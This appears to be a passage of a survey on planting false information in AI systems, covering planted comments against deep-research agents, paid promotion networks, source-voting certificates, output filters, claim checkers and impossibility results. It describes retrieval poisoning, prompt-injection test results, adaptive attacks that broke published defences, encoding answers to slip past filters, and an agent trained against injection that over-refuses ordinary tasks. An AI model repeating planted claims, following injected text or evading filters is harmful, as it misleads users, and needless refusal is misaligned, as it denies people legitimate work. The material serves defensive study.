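A true page therefore helps a lot but does not always correct the answer. Most of the errors involved pictures and videos, which test a model's ability to identify images as well as its use of sources. A clearer case of false pages came up by accident. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly found no such reports, but then claimed, with links to fake news articles, that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs.

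The companies dispute how far the results apply to ordinary users. Full Fact used the developers' interface. Google says the Gemini models were out of date and that its website later debunked the same claims consistently. OpenAI objects that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images. Both points could explain some of the errors.

### Comments on popular pages

A forger can reach people asking about a popular subject by commenting on pages that already rank high in search results, many of which accept comments, instead of creating a new page that outranks them. In research that made the news in June 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested this method on *deep-research agents*, programs that run many searches on a question and write a report with citations.

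The agents' searches vary from run to run but often return the same pages. The researchers asked three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites with user-supplied content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook. For nearly every topic, at least one such page came up for several questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

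The researchers then simulated a false comment on the user-written page that came up most often for each topic. Their software added about 13 words to the search snippet before it reached the agent, so they posted nothing online. One planted comment recommended an invented Mexican restaurant, Sol Azteca, to people near Austin, and the agent called it "highly recommended" in its report.

| System | Received the planted text | Named the invented product or business, once received | Named it, all questions |
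|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The paper's abstract gives the middle range, 38% to 51%. The last column, the product of the other two, is closer to the risk for someone who asks a question. When the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, with longer comments planted on three pages, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. The overall rate was still 18% to 31%.

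The attack's success varied by subject. It worked poorly for an invented cryptocurrency even when the agents received the comment, and the researchers suspect that the model is less likely to accept an unknown currency than an unknown roadside-assistance service. The attack had almost no effect on two groups of questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements because few user-written pages recurred in the search results. But in a later test of 460 questions about supplements with little research behind them, the agents received the planted text for 21.5% of the questions and recommended a nonexistent compound for 10%.

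All these reports came from GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so a current one might do better. The researchers did not attack commercial systems, because that would have required posting false comments on the live web, which they considered unethical. They counted those systems' citations instead, and found that user-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's equivalent. A company's choice of sources evidently has a large effect on how many opportunities outsiders have to insert false information.

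### Promotion as a business

Companies now sell *generative engine optimisation* (GEO), the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will retrieve and cite them. Much of it is ordinary marketing, and the claims may be true, but it still gives the best indication of how many pages one organisation can get a model to retrieve.

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such operation in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, then used the accounts that published them to trace others. They examined 1,985 accounts on three platforms and classed 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. The accounts often posed as news outlets or experts, but on the main platform, Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, which suggests that the operation wrote more for search systems than for human readers.

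In October 2026 the team asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, which products to buy in nine categories. Of the 1,580 cited pages that the team could retrieve, 4.5% came directly from the network's accounts. Including apparent copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%. Counting every page that names the client raises it to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage.

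In a larger set of questions, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named the leading brand in the category. Some clients are well known anyway, so this doesn't prove that the articles worked. Whether an answer named a client was also unrelated to how many articles the network had published about it, so publishing more articles may help less than vendors promise. The same doubt applies to a fake American think tank that published about a hundred reports in nine days to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments, as described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*

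A laboratory study suggests that changing one sentence on a page can be enough to affect a model's answers, once the page is in the collection the model searches. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani (2026) rewrote one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles to mention an invented brand, without praising it. Up to 62.7% of answers then mentioned the brand, depending on the condition. The questions came from the articles themselves, and the model searched only a small collection, so getting a brand into answers would be considerably harder on the open web.

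### Choosing and weighting sources

The simplest defence is to search fewer sites. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight user-content platforms for one agent, the attack stopped, and an automatic grader's average score for the reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The agent lost about two of its 12.5 pages per question and did not search for replacements. The researchers doubt that the grader could detect what was missing, such as first-hand advice on how to cancel a subscription. A blocklist of platforms also doesn't cover an ordinary website like Germain's.

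A hospital or law firm can go further and restrict the model to documents it has approved. This is a strong defence against outsiders, and probably the right one where the subject is narrow and errors could do serious harm. It doesn't remove errors already in the approved documents, and the model can't answer questions about anything they leave out.

A less drastic option is to keep the open web but give reputable sources more weight, which requires deciding whose reputation counts. Baidu's assistant Wenxin took 27% of its citations in the main test from Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform that Baidu owns, and it cited the promotional network more than any other assistant did. A page on Baijiahao benefits from the platform's standing even though no editor has reviewed it. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend judging both the site and the account that published the page, including the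 account's history.

A developer can also train the ranking program to demote pages that someone has rewritten to attract AI systems. Li and colleagues trained theirs on sets of three documents: an original page, a manipulated version of it and another relevant page. The program learned to rank both unmanipulated pages above the manipulated one. The researchers also gave the model written guidance, drawn from earlier successes and failures, on using the remaining pages. Across seven kinds of manipulation and five models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the system kept 94.12% of its use of unmanipulated evidence.

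That reduction is impressive, but it is not a reduction in false statements, because the manipulated pages kept the facts of the originals and changed only the presentation, for example by adding statistics and an authoritative tone. A false page written in plain prose would give this defence much less to detect. Filtering out strange or clumsy language would not help either. It would remove genuine comments first, because Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that snippets with planted text were slightly more fluent than genuine ones.

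### Showing where a claim came from

A system that can't determine whether a page is true can still identify the source, which helps readers judge a claim even when they don't know the correct answer. One question in NPR's test was how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

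Attribution helps only if it is accurate and easy to notice. NPR describes research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. In another answer from NPR's test, Meta AI credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. A pro-Russian video had imitated the magazine. The answer mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that official confirmation was missing.

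A correct citation can also make a false claim seem more credible. A reader who sees three links may assume that three people checked the claim, although the links could all lead back to one author.

### A vote among pages

Requiring several pages to agree can make it possible to prove that a model resists a limited number of false pages. Li and colleagues describe RobustRAG, a 2024 method that has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. This resembles training models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote. When a model reads ten pages together, a persuasive argument or hidden instruction in one can affect how it treats the other nine, but reading them separately limits that page's effect to one of the ten answers.

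Suppose a user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays. The model reads ten pages one at a time, and seven answers are "yes" and three are "no". The developer assumes that an adversary planted at most two pages. Even if both are among the seven, the eight genuine pages favour "yes" by five to three, so the planted pages did not create the majority.

A certificate in the usual sense has to prove the stronger claim that the answer would have been the same without the adversary. Whether the answer would have been the same depends on how the planted pages got into the results. Let *a* be the number of votes for the winning answer, *b* the number for the runner-up and *f* the largest possible number of planted pages.

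- If the planted pages were extra, the answer is safe when a − f > b. Here 7 − 2 = 5, which is more than 3.
- If each planted page took the place of a genuine one, the answer is safe when a − f > b + f. Here both sides equal 5, so the original vote could have been a tie.

In web search, a false page usually replaces another page, because a system that keeps ten pages drops one whenever it adds a new one. A false comment that changes a page's answer also counts as a replacement. To withstand two replacements, the original vote must be at least eight to two, since they could reduce it to six to four.

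The method has drawbacks. The model has to answer separately for each of the ten pages, and a program has to recognise that "open daily" and "yes, on Mondays" are the same vote. Longer answers are harder to compare. The model may also fail to answer a question that needs facts from two pages, such as whether one museum is older than another, because it reads each page alone. Because the same model reads every page, a falsehood it learned in training could affect all ten votes.

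When a subject has no true pages, the vote count still shows how weak the support for an answer is. If Germain's article is the only one of ten pages that names a hot-dog champion, and the model abstains on the other nine, that champion wins by one vote to none. If even one page may be planted, this answer can't be certified, because removing one vote leaves it with no lead. A cautious system would decline to answer, but it would also decline to answer about a real event that only one local newspaper had reported.

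Later defences for retrieved text include TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages, and GRADA, which reranks passages by how they relate to each other. Li and colleagues note that these methods, like RobustRAG, rely on malicious text containing a falsehood, an instruction or the attacker's chosen answer. They are therefore better suited to false pages than to factually accurate marketing.

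### Ten pages from one author

The certificate depends entirely on *f*, and a developer whose model searches the web has little reason to think that *f* is two. One campaign in the Chinese network promoted a bicycle brand with 1,185 articles from 188 accounts. Many of the articles described a traditional hierarchy of manufacturers, "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

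Suppose seven of the ten pages a model reads come from such a network, and the other three are honest and disagree. A vote by page favors the network seven to three. If the developer has wrongly assumed that at most two pages are planted, the same calculation as before supports the network's claim, even though the arithmetic is correct.

The remedy is to give each independent source one vote, however many pages it has. The network's seven pages then count as one vote, and the accurate pages win by three to one. Tang and colleagues similarly recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence and merge near-identical titles and copies before writing an answer.

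Bayes' rule shows how much independence is worth. In the earlier example, one report raised the probability of a claim from 0.2 to 0.69, because such reports were nine times as likely if the claim was true. Three independent reports multiply the starting odds of 0.25 by nine three times:

0.25 × 9 × 9 × 9 ≈ 182 to 1, or a probability of about 0.995

If two of the three writers copied the third, the copies add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.69. If one forger wrote all three pages and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the probability stays at 0.2. The pages may look the same in all these cases.

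Merging obvious copies would catch only part of the Chinese network. Only about 14% of the promotional articles whose titles the researchers compared had a near-identical title on another account. Patterns among accounts were more revealing, such as several accounts promoting the same obscure client within a day. In a hand-checked sample from Bilibili, the researchers' rule for identifying the network's accounts found 92% of them, and 92% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the network. But the researchers estimate that their search had reached only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts it could have found by client name. An assistant also has only seconds to judge its sources.

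Copying is even harder to trace between sites with separate owners. In one run, Wenxin cited two articles to support the bicycle hierarchy, one from the network the researchers had mapped and one from PCauto, a motoring site outside it. The articles share a 2,630-character passage, and the researchers couldn't establish which site had copied the other. The two articles probably count as one independent source of evidence.

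Merging sources can also weaken the support for true claims. If forty newspapers print the same report from a news agency, they count as one source, so two unrelated blogs with a false version would outweigh them. A developer can avoid that by giving the agency more weight than a blog, but then has to justify which sources to trust.

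## Filtering outputs, and why a filter does not guarantee truth

A developer who can't keep every false page away from a model can still add an *output filter*, a separate check that blocks or alters an answer before the user reads it. The filter can catch falsehoods from training data, the prompt or a retrieved page. But people use "filter" for three different checks, and users usually want the one that no program can carry out directly.

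### Rules, support and truth

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot retrieves the forged guideline from the earlier example, which gives a drug's dose as two tablets a day instead of one. A customer asks about the dose, and the chatbot answers: "Adults take two tablets a day. Ask your pharmacist if you take other medicines."

| Check | Question | What the filter compares the answer with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
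| Rule | Does the answer break a rule? | A policy, such as a ban on medical advice without a warning | Pass |
| Support | Does a source back the answer? | The retrieved guideline | Pass |
| Truth | Is the answer true? | The dose that is right for the drug | Fail |

The answer is polite, carries a warning and matches its source exactly. It is false because the source is false.

No program can compare a sentence with the world. A filter meant to check truth can only check whether a source that the developer trusts more than the model supports the sentence. Alber and colleagues, for example, checked medical answers against a knowledge graph. Such checks are still useful. If the chatbot had misread the forged guideline and answered "three tablets", a check against the guideline could have caught the error.

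### How a claim checker works

Automatic checkers for long answers mostly work in the same way, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, such as "adults take two tablets a day". Some checkers drop statements that nobody could verify, such as "this drug is pleasant to take".
2. The software searches for evidence about each claim, usually on the web.
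3. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The software combines the verdicts. A benchmark turns them into a score, while a filter deletes the unsupported claims or blocks the whole answer.

The first step, extracting claims from an answer, can be very reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and the model had left out three claims.

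Searching and judging are much weaker. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on two sets of model-written answers. The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each checker passed as supported.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Passed, VeriFastScore test set | Passed, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 89% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 69% | 42% |
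| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3 | 42% | 36% |

On the hand-labelled FaStFact-Bench, even the best checker accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. More searching doesn't solve the problem, since SAFE ran over a hundred searches per answer and did worse than checkers that ran a few. Some errors come from misjudging the evidence. While training EAVer, the researchers collected 794 cases in which the search had returned enough evidence but the model reached the wrong verdict. The model accepted an unsupported claim in 405 of these cases and rejected a supported one in the other 389.

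These tests also have only two labels, so a true claim is marked "unsupported", just like an invented one, if the search finds nothing about it. The verdict therefore depends on where the checker looks. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models to be more accurate. Changing the source of evidence, or the model that judged it, moved the scores more than any of the methods did. A developer who quotes an accuracy figure for a filter should therefore state which search engine and which judge produced it.

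### When the checker finds the same forgery

A checker that looks up the dose will probably run much the same search as the chatbot did. If the forged guideline ranks first in both searches, the checker finds a document that gives the dose as two tablets and passes the claim. One forged page can therefore get past both programs without either malfunctioning.

The checker can also share the chatbot's training data, because it is usually another language model trained on much the same web text. EAVer, for example, rates its confidence in each claim and searches only when a group of related claims includes one it is less sure of, so it needs only three searches per answer. If it had learned a falsehood in training, it could be highly confident in the claim and pass it without searching. When EAVer does search, it writes a short summary of the evidence and reuses it for the related claims, so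 a single forged page could make several false claims appear supported. Benchmarks made of ordinary model answers don't measure either risk.

One remedy is to give the checker a different source, such as a curated medical database that outsiders can't edit. This works where the database is correct and covers the subject. Using another company's model as the checker helps less than one might expect, because both companies have probably trained on the same crawled pages.

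### Ten thousand answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them false, and a filter blocks 90% of the false answers and 5% of the true ones. The 90% figure is generous, since no checker in the table above comes close to it.

| | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 200 | 9,800 |
| Blocked | 180 | 490 |
| Released | 20 | 9,310 |

The filter lowers the error rate among released answers from 2% to about 0.2%, or 20 in 9,330. Most developers would be right to use one like it. But nearly three-quarters of the answers it blocks are true, 490 in all. If it missed 36% of the false answers instead of 10%, 72 would get through and the error rate would be about 0.8%.

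Passing the filter does not guarantee that an answer is true. Of the 9,330 released answers, 20 are false, and a user has no way to tell which ones.

The calculation also assumes that the filter has the same chance of catching every false answer, which is unlikely if the checker shares the chatbot's sources. Suppose 50 of the 200 false answers repeat a forgery that the checker also accepts. All 50 get through, along with 15 of the other 150, so users receive 65 false answers instead of 20. The average error rate is still only 0.7%, but the filter does not protect customers who ask about that drug.

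An adversary can also search for falsehoods that pass the filter. If each new wording of a falsehood has an independent 10% chance of passing, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and 44 attempts give 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that rejects one version will often reject a similar one. But an adversary with a copy of the filter can test versions in private and publish one that gets through.

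Developers can carry out the same search by accident when they train a model to score well on a checker. One of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested rewards the model for each claim that the evidence supports, even if the claim is irrelevant to the question. After training, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. When the researchers stopped counting such claims, the measured accuracy of every method that gives long answers fell by 4 to 15 percentage points.

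### Asking the model twice

Some filters use no outside evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had a model answer each question twice and judge whether its answers agreed. If they did, the software released the first answer. Otherwise, the model abstained. The test used 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models from late 2025. The error rates below follow from the reported scores.

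| Model | Correct, no filter | Correct, with filter | Wrong, no filter | Wrong, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter removed two-thirds of the wrong answers and one-seventh of the correct ones. This is a good tradeoff wherever a wrong answer is worse than a missing one.

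The filter relies on made-up details changing from one attempt to the next, but a planted falsehood usually stays the same. If the forged guideline is in the context both times, the chatbot will probably answer "two tablets" both times, and the filter will release the answer.

### Generating and judging

It may seem that a model able to recognise valid statements should be able to produce them. The same team had earlier proved a relation between the two abilities. In the theorem of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a pretrained model satisfies

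err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors.
- err_iiv is the error rate on a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half the test statements are valid ones drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The model counts as judging a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that are plausible enough to consider.
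- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it judges valid and the total probability that those statements have in the training distribution.

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Each erroneous statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model judges it valid only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The last two terms of the formula cover valid statements that the model fails to recognise.

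A version of the theorem for questions uses the numbers of valid and wrong answers to each question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the model misjudges 10% of the test statements and δ is 1%, it must give a wrong answer at least 20 − 0.5 − 1 = 18.5% of the time.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't seen. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

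A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model's δ is close to 1 and the lower bound drops to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful system that never hallucinates. It answers questions stored in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no further training.

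That conclusion is right, but it only covers answers the model makes up. The theorem assumes training data without errors, and the example assumes a correct database. If someone has put the forged dose in the database, the system will answer "two tablets" every time. Letting it abstain doesn't prevent this, because it is repeating a stored answer rather than guessing.

How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of nine points puts the threshold at 90%. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty in the question, the unfiltered answers of all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine, which is worse than never answering. A pharmacy could set a very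 high threshold, but the model would still give a false answer if a forgery raised its confidence above that threshold.

### What a detector has to learn from

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could learn from examples to detect false outputs. Their theorem covers a program that reads an unlimited sequence of true statements and must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether a model produces false outputs.

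Suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or just the numbers up to some limit, and the model outputs every number. A detector that has read every number up to 1,000 can't tell whether 1,001 is false or hasn't come up yet. If it concludes that there is a limit, the next example may prove it wrong, and this can happen endlessly. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detectors trained only on true statements fail in this way for most collections of possible worlds. If an expert also supplies false statements labeled as false, a detector can always succeed eventually.

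This is a good argument for training filters on labelled errors, which developers already do. It helps less against a forger, because the theorem assumes that nobody has corrupted the examples and sets no limit on how long the detector may take. In the weeks after a forger invents a disease, experts may not yet have labelled the claim as false.

### Undecidable properties and hard puzzles

According to two further results, some filters can't exist or can't run in a reasonable time. Both results mainly concern keeping dangerous material from people who want it.

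In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that blocked all malware and no other programs would need such a method. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length.

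Their second argument does cover answers of limited length. A user can tell the model to encode its answer, for example by shifting every letter three places, and then decode it afterward. If the filter doesn't know which code the user has, any innocent-looking answer could be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that judges meaning has to block everything or nothing. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to withhold weapon-making instructions. It matters much less for false information, because a customer who takes the wrong dose on the model's advice has read that advice in plain language.

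Glukhov and colleagues also show how a user can assemble forbidden material from harmless parts, such as ransomware built from functions that the model wrote in separate conversations. Similarly, in Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o often promoted conspiracy theories by choosing suggestive facts, and a claim checker that judged each fact on its own would have passed most of them.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation. From this they prove two things:

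- There are models for which no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.
- For any model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. This remains true even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

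The researchers constructed these models for the proof and accept that the models' behaviour may be contrived, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, as when an attacker took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair warning to anyone who promises a filter that works for every possible model, but it is not evidence that filters fail on a particular ordinary model. The theorems are also about harm, not falsehood, so a developer could accept them and still have an excellent filter for wrong doses.

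### The theorem on hallucination control

The 2025 impossibility theorem by Karpowicz, which he has since revised, sounds more relevant because it deals with hallucination directly. He treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction. Each part holds some of the model's knowledge, and the parts compete to shape the answer. He would like the result to have four properties:

- The parts report truthfully what they hold.
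- The answer shows no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- Every relevant part contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

He proves that no way of combining the parts can achieve all four when the parts compete over a fact they all hold. In his example, a user asks a model how trade talks between two countries ended. The model has learned about the talks but not the outcome. "They agreed to cut tariffs by 15%" is satisfying but made up. "I'm not certain about any of this" casts doubt even on what the model has learned. "They were negotiating a trade agreement, but I don't know the outcome" is accurate, but many users will like it less than the invented answer.

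The mathematics is easiest to follow when the parts of the model produce probabilities. Suppose one part gives the next word a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and the model uses the average, 0.5. The loss on the average is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, which is better than 1.20, the average of the two separate losses. Karpowicz counts the difference as confidence that the parts did not supply. If both parts had given 0.5, there would be no difference.

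The theorem proves less than its title suggests. Karpowicz points out that dividing the model into parts differently changes the excess confidence without changing the model's output, and that an answer with excess confidence may be correct. The theorem therefore does not prove that every model must produce falsehoods, or that any particular answer is false.

The theorem has even less bearing on inserted falsehoods. If the training data consistently gave the dose as two tablets, all the relevant parts of the model might agree on it. The conflict that the theorem requires would then be absent, so the theorem would not rule out a perfectly balanced but wrong answer.

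### Proof checkers

For mathematics there is a filter that does give a guarantee. A *proof checker*, such as Lean, is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from the axioms, or from earlier steps, by fixed rules. Here is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Let a and b be even. By definition, a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n.
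2. Then a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. By the distributive law, this equals 2(m + n).
4. So a + b is twice a whole number, which is the definition of even.

Suppose a forger fills a model's training data with papers claiming that the sum of two odd numbers is odd. The model may repeat the claim and write a convincing proof of it. Since 1 + 1 = 2, any such proof must contain a bad step, and the checker will reject it. The checker's rules don't depend on the training data, so adding more forged papers makes no difference, and neither does trying more versions of the false proof. The same guarantee holds if the forgery is in the prompt or if someone built the model to deceive.

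Undecidability is not an obstacle either. No program can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, but a checker only has to confirm a proof that the model supplies. A true statement therefore gets no certificate until the model finds a proof. Similarly, instead of having a filter guess whether a program will ever delete a user's files, developers can require a proof that it won't and reject any program without such a proof.

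The guarantee holds only if the axioms don't contradict each other, the core of the checker has no errors, and the formal statement means what the user thinks it means. Designers keep the core small so that people can inspect it. A forger could violate the third condition by altering a library of definitions so that 1 counts as a prime number, and the checker would then correctly accept a proof that 1 is prime. A person therefore still has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, though not the proof.

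Most factual questions have no such checker because their answers don't follow from axioms. The right dose of a drug depends on what happens to patients who take it. A checker can handle this question only if somebody enters the trial results, or the guideline, as a premise. It can then confirm that the conclusion follows from the premise, which makes it a very strict support check. If the premise is the forged guideline, "two tablets a day" has a valid proof. Many everyday claims are also hard to state formally. "Bixonimania is rare" would need an exact definition of "rare" and an agreed test for who has the disease.

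A filter can come close to guaranteeing the truth of answers about some facts, because a record creates those facts. If a shop's returns policy allows 30 days, customers have 30 days because of the policy, so a filter can compare answers with the authentic policy. The developer could go further and release only answers that a person has approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues note that this makes the model much less useful, but a shop with a few dozen common questions might accept that. A medical guideline does not make its contents true. If it recommends two tablets a day and that is an overdose, an answer can match the guideline and still be wrong.

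## Testing what remains and wording the claim

Source rules, careful training and filters all let some false answers through, so anyone claiming that a model resists inserted falsehoods has to measure how many remain. Even if a test finds none, the model could still give many false answers.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers plant 3,000 falsehoods, one at a time, and the model repeats none of them. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

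(1 − p)^3000

A model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. A model with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
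|---|---|---|
| 129 | 2.3% | 23,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row is a real case. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, hidden instructions never succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. The result also depended on two extra layers of software, one that scans incoming data and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the success rate was 3.7%.

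Trials are often not fully independent. If testers write 60 falsehoods and reword each one 50 times, they have 3,000 trials, but a model that resists one wording of a falsehood will usually resist the others. In the worst case, the 3,000 trials are only as informative as 60 independent ones, and the bound is about 5%.

The bound also covers only inputs like those in the test, and an adversary will look for others. A random test of 3,000 questions would probably miss a weakness that affects one question in 100,000, but an adversary who finds that weakness can use it every time.

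Results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, varied widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that an injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, which would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A failure rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the setting and the number of attempts.

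### A test plan

Each route of insertion needs its own set of cases and its own result.

| Route | What testers do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train a small model, or fine-tune a copy of the real one, on documents with known falsehoods | The falsehood changes direct answers or tasks that depend on it |
| Weights | Compare the hash of the model file with the one the developer published | The hashes differ |
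| Prompt | State a falsehood, take it for granted in a question, and insist on it | The model asserts the falsehood, or builds on it without an "if" |
| Stored memory | Get the software to save a false note, then start a new conversation | The model treats the note as fact |
| Retrieved pages | Add false pages to a private copy of the search results | The model repeats the claim as fact, or loses a correct answer it gave before |

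The first row gives the weakest evidence, because hardly anyone can afford to retrain a commercial model for a test, so most tests would use a small one. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning removed more of a planted preference from larger models, so a test on a small model may understate how much fine-tuning would remove from a commercial one. For other falsehoods, the test could overstate it.

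**True corrections.** If every claim in the test is false, a model that never changes an answer gets a perfect score. Prompt injection research has run into a similar problem. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to resist injected instructions, then gave them ordinary tasks with no attack. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of these tasks before the training and about 16% after supervised fine-tuning on successful attacks. A likely reason is that the agent had learned to give up whenever a document contained anything phrased as a command.

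One training method rewards an agent only if it finishes the user's task and also ignores the injected one. Testers can score resistance to false information in the same way by writing cases in pairs, with one true correction and one false one in the same style. The model earns a point only if it accepts the true correction and rejects the false one, so a model that always resists or always gives way scores zero.

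Each pair has to include something the model can use to tell the two cases apart, such as a record in a database it can consult. Otherwise, passing the test would require what the two-worlds argument rules out. Testers can still use pairs that lack such evidence, but it is only fair to pass the model if it names the source of the claim or abstains.

Suppose a test has 900 famous facts and 100 obscure ones, and the model fails on 20 of the obscure facts and none of the famous ones. The overall failure rate is 2%, but the rate on obscure facts is 20%, and an adversary can choose to target only those. Developers should report the two rates separately. The obscure group should include newly invented people, products and diseases. Testers have to keep the invented examples private and replace any that become famous, as the invented disease bixonimania did.

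The University of Arizona study found that models accept some falsehoods only after many repetitions. Testers should therefore record the failure rate at several points in a long conversation. They should also include some conversations in which the user turns out to be right.

**Testers who adapt.** An "adaptive" attacker can mean one who knows how the defence works, or one who tries an attack, studies the result and revises it (He and colleagues). A serious test needs testers who do both. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

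To adapt a false web page, a tester studies how the search system ranks sources and rewrites the page until the model repeats the false claim. Automated tools can do much of this, but Anthropic finds that human security researchers are consistently better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Adapting false training data is much slower because each revision requires another training run.

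### Why the number of attacks misleads

Developers often report testing a model against thousands of attacks. Experiments published by He and colleagues in November 2026 give reason to ask how many of those attacks were really different from one another.

The researchers compared two automatic attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool used reinforcement learning to write hidden instructions against a small model across 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every instruction that worked. They then trained the model to resist the instructions kept from one tool and tested it on 40 other tasks, using three attack methods that were not in its training. The table gives the success rate of whichever method succeeded most often.

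| Model and training method | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15% | 20% |

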